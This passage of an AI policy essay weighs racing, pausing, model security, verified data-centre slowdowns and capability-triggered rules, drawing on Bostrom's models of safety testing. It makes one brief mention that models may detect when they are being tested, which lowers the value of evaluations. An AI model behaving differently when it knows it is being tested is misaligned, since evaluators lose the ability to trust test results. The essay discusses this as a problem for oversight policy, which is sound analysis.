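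The same reasoning doesn't support racing. If a country races because it wrongly expects transformative AI by 2030, it may provoke a rival into a contest that continues through the 2030s, and it may give up safety research that it had plenty of time to do. A year-long pause has a similar problem if the rival keeps going. Both policies are risky because they depend on guessing the arrival date, while better security and testing leave a country free to change its mind.

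### Measures that help on either timeline

Security against theft is useful whether a country wants to race, keep its lead or use that lead to slow down. If a rival steals the leader's model, it gets the result of the leader's work whether the leader is racing or pausing. Companies can't reach the highest levels of security within a few months, so they have to start before they know when advanced AI will arrive. Security measures slow researchers down, and tight secrecy could keep out the independent evaluators who check the models. If advanced AI takes a long time to arrive, some of the protected methods will also be obsolete by then.

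Better evaluation can help even if it doesn't make any model safer. In the earlier invented example with *v* at 0.5, going ahead is slightly better than delay at an average risk of 0.30. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50, and a delay reduces either by a sixth.

| True risk | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.802 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.510 |

A perfect test would let the leader go ahead in the safer case and delay in the more dangerous one. The expected value would be 0.683, compared with 0.665 for going ahead without a test. That gain of 0.018 is twice the difference between going ahead and delaying without a test. Real tests would be worth less, especially if models can tell when someone is testing them.

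A way to verify a slowdown gives governments the option of one without committing them to it. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level when dangerous systems were close, they could suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. It should be easier to confirm that a data centre is idle than to find out what its chips are computing. But idle data centres can't serve customers, so a long pause verified this way would be very expensive. Equipment that can tell training from ordinary use would allow a longer pause.

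Bostrom also worries that the organisations that enforce a pause could become too powerful or keep it going indefinitely. Governments could reduce these dangers by building the inspection system first and agreeing separately on when to start and stop using it. They would still need to keep officials from using it for other purposes.

### Acting on capabilities instead of dates

A government that doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive could set a capability threshold like the one the Institute for Progress's contributors proposed. For example, it could require a slowdown once AI can complete most of a leading company's research projects without human help. The rule would take effect in 2028 if AI reached the threshold then, but companies wouldn't have to slow down ten years too early if it took until 2038. People with different timelines could support the same rule, since those who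 expect slow progress would expect it not to restrict companies for years.

Bostrom's model shows the advantage of safety tests over a fixed schedule. The initial risk is one of seven levels from 1% to 99%, and the decision-maker doesn't know which. The AI takes a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing equals the current risk. In one case, superintelligence is five years away. Under the best policy, the launch then comes about five months after it becomes possible if the initial risk was 1%, and 5.6 years after if it was 99%. On average, the tests lengthen the pause from 1.5 years to three and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

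Tests don't always lead to more caution. In another of Bostrom's cases, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results make an earlier launch worthwhile. Launching earlier may be right given his values, but someone who cares more about future generations would want a stricter test.

Measurements can also fail when they matter most. METR can no longer reliably measure the task horizons of the best models, so a rule triggered by a 100-hour horizon would need new tests before anyone could apply it. Companies would have an incentive to understate how close they were to the threshold, so outside evaluators would need access to unreleased models and the authority to decide whether a model had crossed it. A rule that used several measurements would be harder to evade but would cause more false alarms.

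Bostrom thinks a rule allowing development only when it meets safety standards could in theory be better than a ban, but that sensible standards would be difficult to write. The conditions for ending a slowdown may be harder to write than those for starting one. If the rule requires proof that an AI is safe, the slowdown might never end. If the slowdown ends automatically after six months, companies could continue with a model that had failed every test. One compromise is to let the slowdown expire unless an independent agency renews it and publishes its reasons each time.

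A capability rule also comes too late for any preparation that takes longer than the warning it gives. Suppose the rule takes effect when AI automates coding, and takeoff then lasts 18 months. A government could stop a training run within days, but inspectors who needed two years to prepare their equipment would finish six months after takeoff ended. They would have to start before AI automated coding.
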